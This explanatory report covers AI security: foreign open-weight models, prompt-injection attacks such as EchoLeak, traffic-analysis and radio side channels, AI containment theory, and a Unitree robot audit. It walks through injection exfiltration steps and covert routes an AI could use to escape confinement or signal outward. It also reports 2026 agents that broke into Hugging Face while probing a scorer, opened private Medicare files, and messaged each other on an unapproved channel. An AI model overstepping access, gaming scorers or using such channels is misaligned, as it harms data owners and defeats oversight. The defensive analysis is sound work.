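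By the committees' figures, American models cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text when a customer pays for hosted access. Uren notes that the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run a model itself, so the figure does not show how much Airbnb saves. Quality matters too. Bot Mutiny reported that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones.

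Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, criticized the companies, saying they will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash's precautions are evidence against such a general claim, although the description comes from the company itself. A better argument for regulation is that each firm considers its own losses, not the country's. If hundreds of firms use the same model, one hidden flaw could expose all of them at once, and no single firm has much reason to take that risk into account.

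In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Committee on Homeland Security publicised, the committees' chairmen acknowledged the companies' reasons of lower costs and greater customisation. They called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". Such safeguards would put a model that sorts restaurant photographs under lighter rules than one that controls a water system.

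Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That phrase could refer to a future American ban as easily as to spying. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also has a business reason to switch, because it develops the rival Grok models.

### The cost of waiting

The chairmen's strongest practical argument is that keeping risky technology out costs less than removing it after adoption. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned about telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere's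 customers learned which Chinese model its flagship Composer 2 was built on only after an independent developer identified it.

DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. It told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately. A company that waits for better evidence could therefore still switch quickly in many cases, but might need months where a model is built into a larger system. This supports early limits on models embedded in power grids or water systems more than it supports a ban on every use.

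The comparison with Huawei also leaves out a difference that favours the sceptics. Telecom equipment needs software updates for years, and each one brings a risk, while downloaded weights don't change. Alibaba cannot later add spying to Airbnb's copy of Qwen unless Airbnb installs a newer version.

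## The case that outsiders are the main danger

Many security researchers worry less about an assistant's maker than about strangers who can reach the assistant. In their view, a third party can turn an assistant into a listening device even if an honest company built it and a careful firm installed it. The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) quotes Edgars Nemse, whose foundation uses AI agents to settle disputes. He argues that an attacker who gets an agent to read the right text may be able to do as much as one who has the user's password. Other outsiders only watch the assistant's network traffic or pick up radio emissions from the machine it runs on.

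### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection can leak data when an assistant reads private material, also reads text from strangers, and has some way to send information out. The meeting-room assistant described earlier meets all three conditions in a normal week. Suppose someone posing as a supplier sends the firm an email containing instructions for the assistant. When an employee later asks for a summary of the week's correspondence, the assistant reads those instructions too. If it follows them, it searches the meeting transcripts and puts what it finds into a web request. The attacker doesn't need access to the microphone, because the assistant has already transcribed the meeting.

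Removing any one of these abilities prevents the leak but also disables much of the product. An assistant that answers email has to read strangers' messages, look up the firm's own information and send a reply. Menlo's 2026 survey of consumer AI, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 29% to their cloud storage, but only 20% to their financial accounts.

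The planted text can also be invisible to the user. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Park hid instructions in an image that looked blank and in Word text formatted as hidden. In one test, he uploaded a Word file disguised as an actor's CV to an experimental agent his team had built. When the user asked a suitable question, the agent ran the code in the file, sent sensitive data to an outside server and reported that the task was complete.

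A model has trouble resisting such instructions because of the way it receives text. The maker's standing instructions, the user's question and the stranger's email all go into one sequence, and the model computes the next fragment from the whole of it. Training makes the model more likely to follow its user than a quoted email, but nothing in the software enforces this. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that the technology inherently does not distinguish between instructions and data.

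SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the NCSC therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. It calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker can trick the model into using powers the attacker lacks.

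Developers can train models to give instructions priority, mark outside text as data and screen it for planted commands. These measures reduce successful attacks, but Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of them effectively worthless, since a single success can release the data. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99^100). This verdict is a little harsh, because 99 blocked emails might alert the firm to the attack. But Google's security team takes a similar long-term view, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from. Designers can also restrict what the assistant can reach and send, which does not depend on recognising the attack.

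### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a firm's internal data. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office software, and it can read whatever its user can read. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the flow:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot.
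2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and writes sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's chat window fetches the image automatically, and the request delivers the details to the attacker.

Aim's attack got past three Microsoft safeguards: a classifier that screened incoming text for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a restriction that let the chat window load images only from approved addresses. The approved addresses included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other sites, so the data left through that service.

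Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The leak happens only when the employee asks Copilot a question that brings up the email, so the attacker cannot control the timing.

Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, a month before the details became public. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. It also began stripping certain links and embedded images from outside content, and it reportedly gave customers options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives Microsoft's severity rating for the flaw as 9.3 out of 10 and the US government vulnerability database's rating as 7.5.

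The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that targeted users who had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email made the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a web address with their contents written into it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so a firm that recorded all its network traffic might have found no trace of the leak.

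### Hijacked agents in 2026

In 2026 the security firm Salt Labs tested Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. When the researchers emailed it hidden instructions, Manus began to carry them out, then stopped and warned the owner. Next, they emailed it code disguised in an unusual encoding. Manus decoded the email, apparently to display it, and in doing so ran the code on a server. It warned the owner only afterwards, which would be too late if the code had copied the inbox.

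Salt Labs used harmless test code to show that a stranger's email could run a program inside an agent with access to private mail. TechRadar does not report that any mail leaked, and the flaw has since been patched.

An outsider can sometimes hijack an assistant without planting text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found a way for any other extension in the same browser to hijack Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Claude for Chrome waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. A malicious extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. This happened silently if the user had switched on "Act without asking". The attacker would first have to get the user to install the extension, which is harder than sending an email. In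 August, Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) claimed that xAI's Grok had leaked full chat histories without a click.

### Eavesdropping on encrypted chats

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation without sending the assistant anything. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each fragment as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but each encrypted fragment is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. Anyone who can observe the traffic can therefore record the fragments' sizes and the time between them. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) lists an internet provider, a state with access to one, and someone on the same Wi-Fi as possible eavesdroppers.

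McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this record reveals what a user asked about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and added stray spaces so that no service could reuse a stored answer. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timings and tested them on 20 phrasings held out of training.

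Their main score combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% on their sample. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%). Google sent many fragments at a time, which may have reduced the leak, but Alibaba's and Anthropic's services also grouped fragments and leaked more.

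Real surveillance would be harder, because few people ask a chatbot about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a stream with 10,000 other conversations for each target one. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is then

r / (r + 10,000 × f)

where r is the share of target conversations the classifier catches and f is the share of other conversations it wrongly flags. For 17 models they projected a precision of 100% with r between 5% and 20%.

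That figure is uncertain because the experiment used only 11,716 other conversations for each model, too few to establish that the classifier never mistakes one for a target. If it caught 20% of the target conversations and made one such mistake in 11,716, precision would fall to 19%. For OpenAI's o1-mini, projected precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier had to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. Microsoft acknowledges that the amount and variety of its data limit these projections. Even 19% precision might satisfy a police force, since a flagged conversation would be about 1,900 times as likely as a random one to concern the forbidden topic. The eavesdropper would still have to choose the topic in advance, and would learn only the topic, not the words.

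The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to each piece of the answer, and Microsoft and Mistral adopted similar padding. On a Microsoft-hosted copy of GPT-4o-mini, the padding cut the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the remaining leak a practical risk. That judgment is more plausible than the 92.9% score suggests. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% against one model, yet when it was set to catch 10% of its targets, only a projected 2.3% of its flags would be correct.

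McDonald and Bar Or also tested two other defences on OpenAI's own GPT-4o-mini service. Grouping five fragments at a time reduced the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. Mixing in dummy packets, which typically doubled or tripled the traffic, reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%. They chose this model for the comparison because it resisted the defences. For most other models they tested, groups of five removed most of the risk. Some providers declined to fix the problem, and several never replied.

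### Radio signals from the machine

An attacker can also eavesdrop with an antenna near the computer. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which won a Distinguished Paper Award at the NDSS security conference, describes an attack of this kind called ModelSpy. ModelSpy targets the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. The GPU's clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit weak radio signals, and their strength varies as the model reads and writes memory. Different kinds of calculation use memory differently, so the pattern reveals what the model is doing at each stage.

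The researchers used a 5 GHz antenna and a radio receiver that fit in a backpack. They trained software to recognise the patterns, first on records of memory use taken inside the GPU, which are clean and easy to collect, and then on a smaller set of radio recordings. The software identified the layers, or successive stages of calculation, with 97.6% accuracy and their settings with 94.0% accuracy across five consumer Nvidia GPUs and 260 model designs that were not in its training data.

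They tested harder conditions on one of the cards, the RTX 3060 Ti:

| Condition | Layers identified | Settings identified |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the machine | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| 5 metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router 1 metre from the machine | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router 2 metres from the machine | 96.6% | 85.5% |

At seven metres, accuracy in identifying layers dropped to 42.3%. Knowing the hardware also helps the attacker. When the researchers trained their software on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, it identified 70.5% of the layers on average.

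ModelSpy reveals the model's design, not the user's secrets. It cannot recover the weights, training data or source code, as Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* points out. A stolen design could still harm people indirectly, because attackers with a similar model of their own could better infer whether a particular patient's record was in a hospital model's training data. But the design of an open-weight model is already public, so someone outside Airbnb's server room would learn little about Qwen that they couldn't download. Large language models often run on several GPUs at once, and the researchers left separating those signals for later work.

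Xiao and colleagues suggest two defences but report no fix by Nvidia. Jamming the signal could disrupt nearby Wi-Fi, while running dummy calculations alongside the real ones would slow the model down and cost money. Most office assistants would need neither defence, because a planted email is a greater threat to their owners than someone in the corridor picking up the signal with equipment in a backpack.

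### How often outsiders succeed outside the laboratory

Researchers discovered all of these attacks, and none of the accounts describes a criminal using one against a real victim. The lack of known victims is stronger evidence in some cases than in others. Microsoft ran the service that EchoLeak attacked, so it could look for signs of misuse, though it also had a reason to hope it found none. According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, there was no indication that anyone had exploited Whisper Leak, but this is very weak evidence because an eavesdropper who only records passing traffic leaves nothing for the victim or the provider to find.

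Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of public web pages, for planted instructions. It looked for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms, SecurityWeek reported. Many of the false alarms were articles and research papers about prompt injection. The genuine cases included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents off a site, search-engine tricks and some attacks. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but did not reproduce the advanced methods in published research, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

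A scan of public web pages cannot find an attack like EchoLeak, which arrives in a private inbox. The situation may also be changing. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents this way.

The best evidence that outsiders obtain real prompts comes from a simpler kind of leak. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts seeded with unique web addresses and fake login details, which raise an alarm when someone uses them. Third parties opened the addresses and tried the logins, according to the security newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos reported signs that intruders had broken into providers, and that companies running models for online marketplaces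 had read customers' prompts without authorisation. Neither explanation requires a hijacked model. The two million figure counts the prompts sent, not those that leaked, so it does not give a leak rate.

Ordinary malware also reaches AI tools. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises three major incidents from a security group's review of the third quarter of 2026. In one, self-spreading malware compromised more than 170 software packages and stole a limited amount of login material from two OpenAI employees' devices. The malware used configuration files for coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. The other two incidents involved no outside attacker and began when AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. OpenAI also disclosed that its research agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites.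 The cases without an outside attacker count against the claim that outsiders are the main danger, although they don't make hijacking less possible.

### Whether the maker still matters

If anyone can hijack an assistant, a ban based on its maker's nationality leaves a large gap. A foreign intelligence service that cannot give Microsoft orders can still try to hijack its assistant by emailing a Microsoft customer. In Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or tested the same Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, on DeepSeek's servers and on Microsoft's. Before the fixes, the classifier scored 99.4% on DeepSeek's service and 99.9% on Microsoft's. Moving the model to an American company's servers would have kept users' prompts from DeepSeek but would not have hidden their topics from an eavesdropper.

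A hijacker must reach each victim and find a flaw that still works, while the maker of a hosted chatbot already receives every prompt. The danger from outsiders is therefore a reason to protect American products too, but it doesn't remove the concern about Chinese law.

The provider also decides whether a flaw gets fixed. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for all its customers at once because it could change the service without their involvement. Officials worry when a Chinese company has that same power. No provider can change an open-weight model that a firm runs on its own server, but if the firm connects the model to email, it has to find and fix such flaws itself.

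## The case that the AI could find channels of its own

Some researchers study containment, which means keeping a powerful AI system behind barriers while people test or use it. They worry about leaks that neither the system's maker nor an outsider created. An optimiser is a process that tries many options and keeps whichever score best, whether or not its designers had those options in mind. The researchers argue that if using some path into or out of the machine raises the score, a capable optimiser may use it even though nobody knew the path existed. It would then never be safe to rely on a list of known channels, such as Lampson's.

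### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the clearest physical example, an electronics experiment by Paul Layzell. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the rate with a resistor and a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted a design without any. He left the design to an evolutionary algorithm, a program that starts with random designs, tests them all, and produces the next generation by combining and varying the better ones.

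The algorithm tested every design on real hardware. Layzell's board held a triangular grid of electronic switches with ten transistors plugged into it. A desktop computer could rewire the transistors by setting all the switches in under a thousandth of a second. Among other small electrical effects, the switches had a slight resistance and could store a little charge, so they could become working parts of a circuit.

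Ten transistors wired at random almost never oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, evolution could not get started, so he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. A design with an average frequency above 60 Hz received the score

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_target is 25 kHz. The lowest and highest frequencies among 20 measurements, taken over 2 milliseconds, are f_min and f_max, and k is a constant that converts frequency to volts. The last bracket is largest when the circuit is exactly on target. The fraction penalises a wandering frequency: a signal that varied between 20 and 25 kHz would lose at least a fifth of the second term. Designs at or below 60 Hz scored only a, because Layzell didn't want to reward circuits for picking up the 50 Hz hum of the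 British mains. He had foreseen one stray signal and excluded it.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency was unstable. Bird and Layzell tentatively concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The signals stayed steady for the 2 milliseconds of each test, long enough to earn a good score.

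To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial and led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone moved a hand close to the board and fell again if that person was electrically connected to earth, which confirmed the high resistance.

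Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as part of the circuit. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Whether the iron was on or off, they worked again only after the computer reset the switches in their original order.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not practically have produced the radio, since a programmer must decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the circuit. They knew of only one earlier device that built its own sensor. In 1958 Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through it, which made threads of iron grow. By supplying more current whenever the device behaved as he wanted, he trained it in about half a day to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100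 Hz one.

### Thompson's chip

A few years before the radio, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex found unplanned connections inside a single chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how he used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The cells had no clock to time the tones. The experiment took two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, and the final circuit appeared to work perfectly.

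Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which mattered. Only 32 did, and some had no wired path to the output. He suspected these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit was fragile. It worked perfectly only within the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved the design to another region of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%, although 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

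### What carries over to a trained model

Neither circuit had an aim. Layzell's algorithm tried designs and discarded most of them, and the radio was among those it kept. The radio could evolve because the score depended on a voltage measured on a real board, so anything that affected the voltage could affect which designs survived.

Training a language model is also a form of optimisation, but its score normally depends on text. The computer measures the difference between the model's output and the desired output, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The calculation runs on digital chips built to give the same result despite small voltage changes or stray radio waves. If a radio signal doesn't change the output, training cannot reward a model for detecting it.

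Bird and Layzell set out three conditions under which a device can develop a new sensor. The device must exist in the physical world, its basic parts must have no fixed roles, and those parts must be sensitive to many kinds of outside influence. A data centre meets the first condition, but chip designers work hard to prevent the other two. Companies also copy a model's weights onto many machines, so a trick that relied on one circuit board would probably fail on most of them. A robot that learned by trial and error on its own motors and sensors would be closer to Layzell's experiment, because quirks of that hardware could affect its score.

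Layzell wanted an oscillator, but his formula also gave a good score to amplified interference. This gap between what he wanted and what he rewarded is the part that carries over best to AI agents. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks can likewise reinforce any shortcut that raises the score, including one its designers never considered. For an agent working through software, the shortcut is more likely to be an unprotected file or a forgotten network connection than a radio, since its actions can reach files and connections directly.

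Unlike the circuits, a capable model has learned from text about networks, radio and human behaviour, so it could plan a route out and try it without thousands of generations of trial and error. The evolved radio is only weak evidence for that danger. It shows that ordinary hardware can contain paths its designers overlooked, but a model would still need a reason to look for one and some control over the hardware to use it. The radio also only received signals from nearby computers and amplified them for a measuring instrument, so nobody outside the laboratory learned anything.

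### Chalmers and Yampolskiy on leakproof systems

Containment theorists usually imagine a system far more capable than today's chatbots. The philosopher David Chalmers considered building such a system inside a simulated world, where people could study it before letting it affect the real world. He concluded that a leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless, because even observing the system lets information out. He also thought that a system much more intelligent than people could persuade them to release it, so designers would also have to stop information about people from getting in. He still recommended simulated worlds for early systems, as safer than giving them bodies.

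Chalmers counts any effect on the outside world as a leak, including an answer that the user asked for. Every useful assistant leaks in this sense, but a firm may still be able to stop its assistant from informing a stranger. His argument applies better to persuasion. However well a firm blocks hidden channels, someone has to read the assistant's answers, and those answers could influence what the reader does.

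Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treated Chalmers's problem as an extension of Lampson's. *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012) defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for restricting what a confined system can communicate. One of Yampolskiy's suggestions was to let the system answer only yes or no. This leaves little room for persuasion, but if the AI and a recipient had agreed on a code, 20 such answers could still pick out one of about a million possible messages (2^20).

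Some channels would be outside such a protocol. IAI's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send Morse code. This example is more modest than an evolved radio, because engineers already know that software can change a fan's speed, but they don't think of the fan as a transmitter. The article describes long-term, secure confinement as unlikely, and the hope is only to give researchers more time to find a permanent solution.

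Yampolskiy argued that nobody should ever release a confined AI. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, was not sure. He expected that someone would eventually build an unconfined system anyway, and thought it would be better if the first one were benign. A decade later, Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

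### From philosophy to engineering

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) took a more practical approach in *The AGI Containment Problem*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with roughly human ability at most mental tasks. They expected that a careful team would test an AGI extensively before using it, and wanted to make those tests safe. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they agreed with critics that containment is not a long-term solution. Its purpose is to protect researchers while they develop systems that would not need containing.

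Babcock and his co-authors also gave a motive for an AI to seek out hidden channels, which the evolved circuit did not have. According to a theory known as "basic AI drives", an advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because these help with most goals. Such a system might falsify its test results or hide copies of itself in the permanent software of other devices. Even if the theory is wrong, they argue, it describes a worst case to prepare for. But a worst case is little indication of how likely a system is to behave this way.

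The paper mentions speculation that an AI could make ordinary components act as radios, but concedes that such attacks "may seem unlikely" and treats common software flaws as more pressing. It also reports a search of a public database of flaws for the main products used to isolate programs. Every major product checked had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. An AI could get out by exploiting a flaw like these that nobody had fixed.

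They also describe ways an AI could send messages without breaking anything. It might adjust its calculations so that a graph of its power use carried a message, or hide text in a picture it had legitimately produced. The reader could be a researcher or someone far away. An employee might then take an apparently harmless step, such as plugging in a cable, without understanding what it would allow.

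Because stronger barriers make research slower and more expensive, Babcock and colleagues propose three levels of containment:

| Level | Cost to the researchers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Low, with simple and convenient tools | Firewalls, virtual machines, software that restricts what a program can do |
| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers, live outside supervision, specialised hardware |
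| Heavy | Severe limits on speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, calculation on encrypted data, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

They doubt that a team racing its competitors would accept heavy containment. They also doubt that light containment would hold a system more intelligent than people. They therefore recommend several different barriers, so that a flaw in one does not defeat the rest. Tripwires would shut the system down on signs of trouble, such as the AI changing its own code, but the staff might switch them off after enough false alarms.

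The guidelines fit commercial AI poorly. They mainly concern a laboratory that can disconnect its machines from the internet, but an office assistant needs a connection to do much of its work. They also advise keeping books on psychology, negotiation and computer security from the AI, because these could help it escape. Developers train large language models on text in which these subjects are common, so it is too late for that precaution by the time anyone tests the finished model.

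### The incomputability argument

A different group claims that the difficulty is mathematical. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. They rely on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof goes like this:

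1. Suppose there is a checker that can examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any isolated program T and write a new program around it. The new program runs T and, if T stops, then does something harmful.
3. T cannot harm anyone by itself, so the new program causes harm only if T stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
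5. No method can do that for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

The same reasoning applies to spying. If the new program ends by sending out a secret, the proof shows that no checker can decide for every program whether it will leak data. To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and his co-authors assume that such a machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They accept that approximate checks may work, but always with some chance of error. They note that people run billions of programs every day with no formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing catastrophic will follow.

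The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its central point is that people can still prove things about a particular program even though no procedure can check all programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. It accepts that real systems may still be too complicated to predict in practice and regards this as a serious source of risk.

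Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises another objection to the mathematics. Alfonseca and colleagues also invoke Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to other properties of programs. Fox finds that the theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible.

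CSER's logical point is sound, but its design advice has become harder to follow. Coding agents write and run new programs as part of their normal work, so their operators cannot know in advance what those programs will be. A one-hour time limit removes the halting problem, because every program will stop within the hour, but the operator still has no way to tell from the limit what a program will do before then.

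The argument also depends on an unusually demanding definition of containment. For Alfonseca and his co-authors, a machine is containable only if its operators can stop it whenever there is reason to predict harm *and* let it act the rest of the time. Disconnecting a computer from the network stops leaks through the network without anyone having to predict harm, but it does not meet the definition because it also blocks harmless messages. Alfonseca and his co-authors acknowledge that an AI sealed in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves, could not give people most of its benefits. Their result is therefore a bigger problem for a filter that tries to recognise bad messages than for a barrier that lets nothing through.

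### Two incidents in 2026

Containment theorists wrote mostly about systems that did not yet exist, but by 2026 AI agents were reaching computers they were not meant to. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Also that year, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

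METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Their information gathering looks like a side effect of pursuing a task rather than a general wish to collect people's data. It resembles Layzell's experiment, in which the search followed whatever improved the score, although the agents, unlike the circuit, could reason about the scorer.

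METR also found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. This supports the containment theorists more than the break-in does, because the agents were using a channel their operators had not intended. The recipients were other agents working on the same test, so the messages are not evidence of a plan to report to anyone outside.

The Medicare incident is harder to interpret, because an agent might open a private file either to look for something its task requires or because it tends to collect private information. To support the second explanation, investigators would need to find that the agent also opened files unrelated to its task, kept copies, or sent them somewhere. The first explanation is simpler, since developers train agents to complete tasks, but the access alone does not prove it. The distinction may matter little to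 someone whose private file was opened. It matters more to developers, because changing the task or its scoring might stop an agent that strays while pursuing a task, whereas a general tendency to collect information would persist in other work.

Researchers could test for such a tendency directly by giving an agent many tasks for which private files are useless, leaving some of these files within reach, and counting how often the agent opens them. An agent that kept opening them would be much better evidence that an AI system might spy for its own purposes than one that opened private files only when they helped with its task, which would just be careless about limits.

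## What tests of connected robots have found

Claims about robots are easier to check than claims about hosted chatbots, because a robot's owner can open it up, read its software and record what it sends. Since 2025, people who did this have found unannounced data transfers, a remote-access service that critics call a backdoor, and a server that let one customer look into thousands of strangers' homes, but no proof that any maker meant to spy.

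### How Alias Robotics examined the G1

The most comprehensive study is of the G1, a humanoid robot that the Chinese company Unitree sells from about $13,500. Universities, research institutions and individual developers made up 74% of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2025, according to a Tech Times report cited in Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026).

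In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025), founder of the security company Alias Robotics, describes taking a G1 apart. Behind the chest cover he found an eight-core processor with 8 gigabytes of memory. He also copied the robot's files, worked out what its main programs do and watched them run. He withheld how he got into the system because others could misuse the method.

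Two layers of encryption protected the robot's settings. The outer layer used the same key in every G1, and Mayoral-Vilches recovered it in under 0.02 seconds. The inner layer depended on hardware details of the individual robot, and he could not decrypt it in more than 500 attempts.

The robot also encrypts its network traffic. To read the messages, Mayoral-Vilches attached a probe to SSL_write, a function programs use to encrypt data for sending, and copied the data just before encryption. He recorded for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. The recording is strong evidence of what those messages contained, but it was short, and the probe would have missed any program that encrypted its data another way.

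### What left the robot

Two of the robot's programs connected to outside servers within five seconds of start-up and stayed connected while it ran. One reports the robot's condition and the other handles software updates. Both use MQTT, a common system for passing short messages between devices and servers. The robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds. The published example lists the battery's charge and cell voltages, the robot's tilt, the position and temperature of its joints, the programs it was running and how much memory they used.

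A third program, for voice chat, was connected to another server. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a shorter paper based on the same ten-minute recording, warns that this connection could carry transcripts of conversations, but it presents no captured transcript.

The robot's sensors and software can collect much more than the reports contained:

| Information | What the robot has | In the captured reports? |
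|---|---|---|
| Battery, joints and balance | Sensors throughout the body | Yes |
| Running programs, processor and memory use | The robot's own system records | Yes |
| Speech | Two microphones, recording continuously | No |
| Video | A depth camera, and software that can stream to Amazon's cloud | No |
| Maps of rooms | A laser scanner and 3D mapping software | No |
| Location | A satellite positioning receiver | No |

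The sensors publish their data on more than 40 internal streams, which the robot's programs use to see, move and respond to speech. According to the shorter paper, the streams are not encrypted, so anyone on the same local network could read them. This is a security weakness, but it does not show that the streams reach Unitree.

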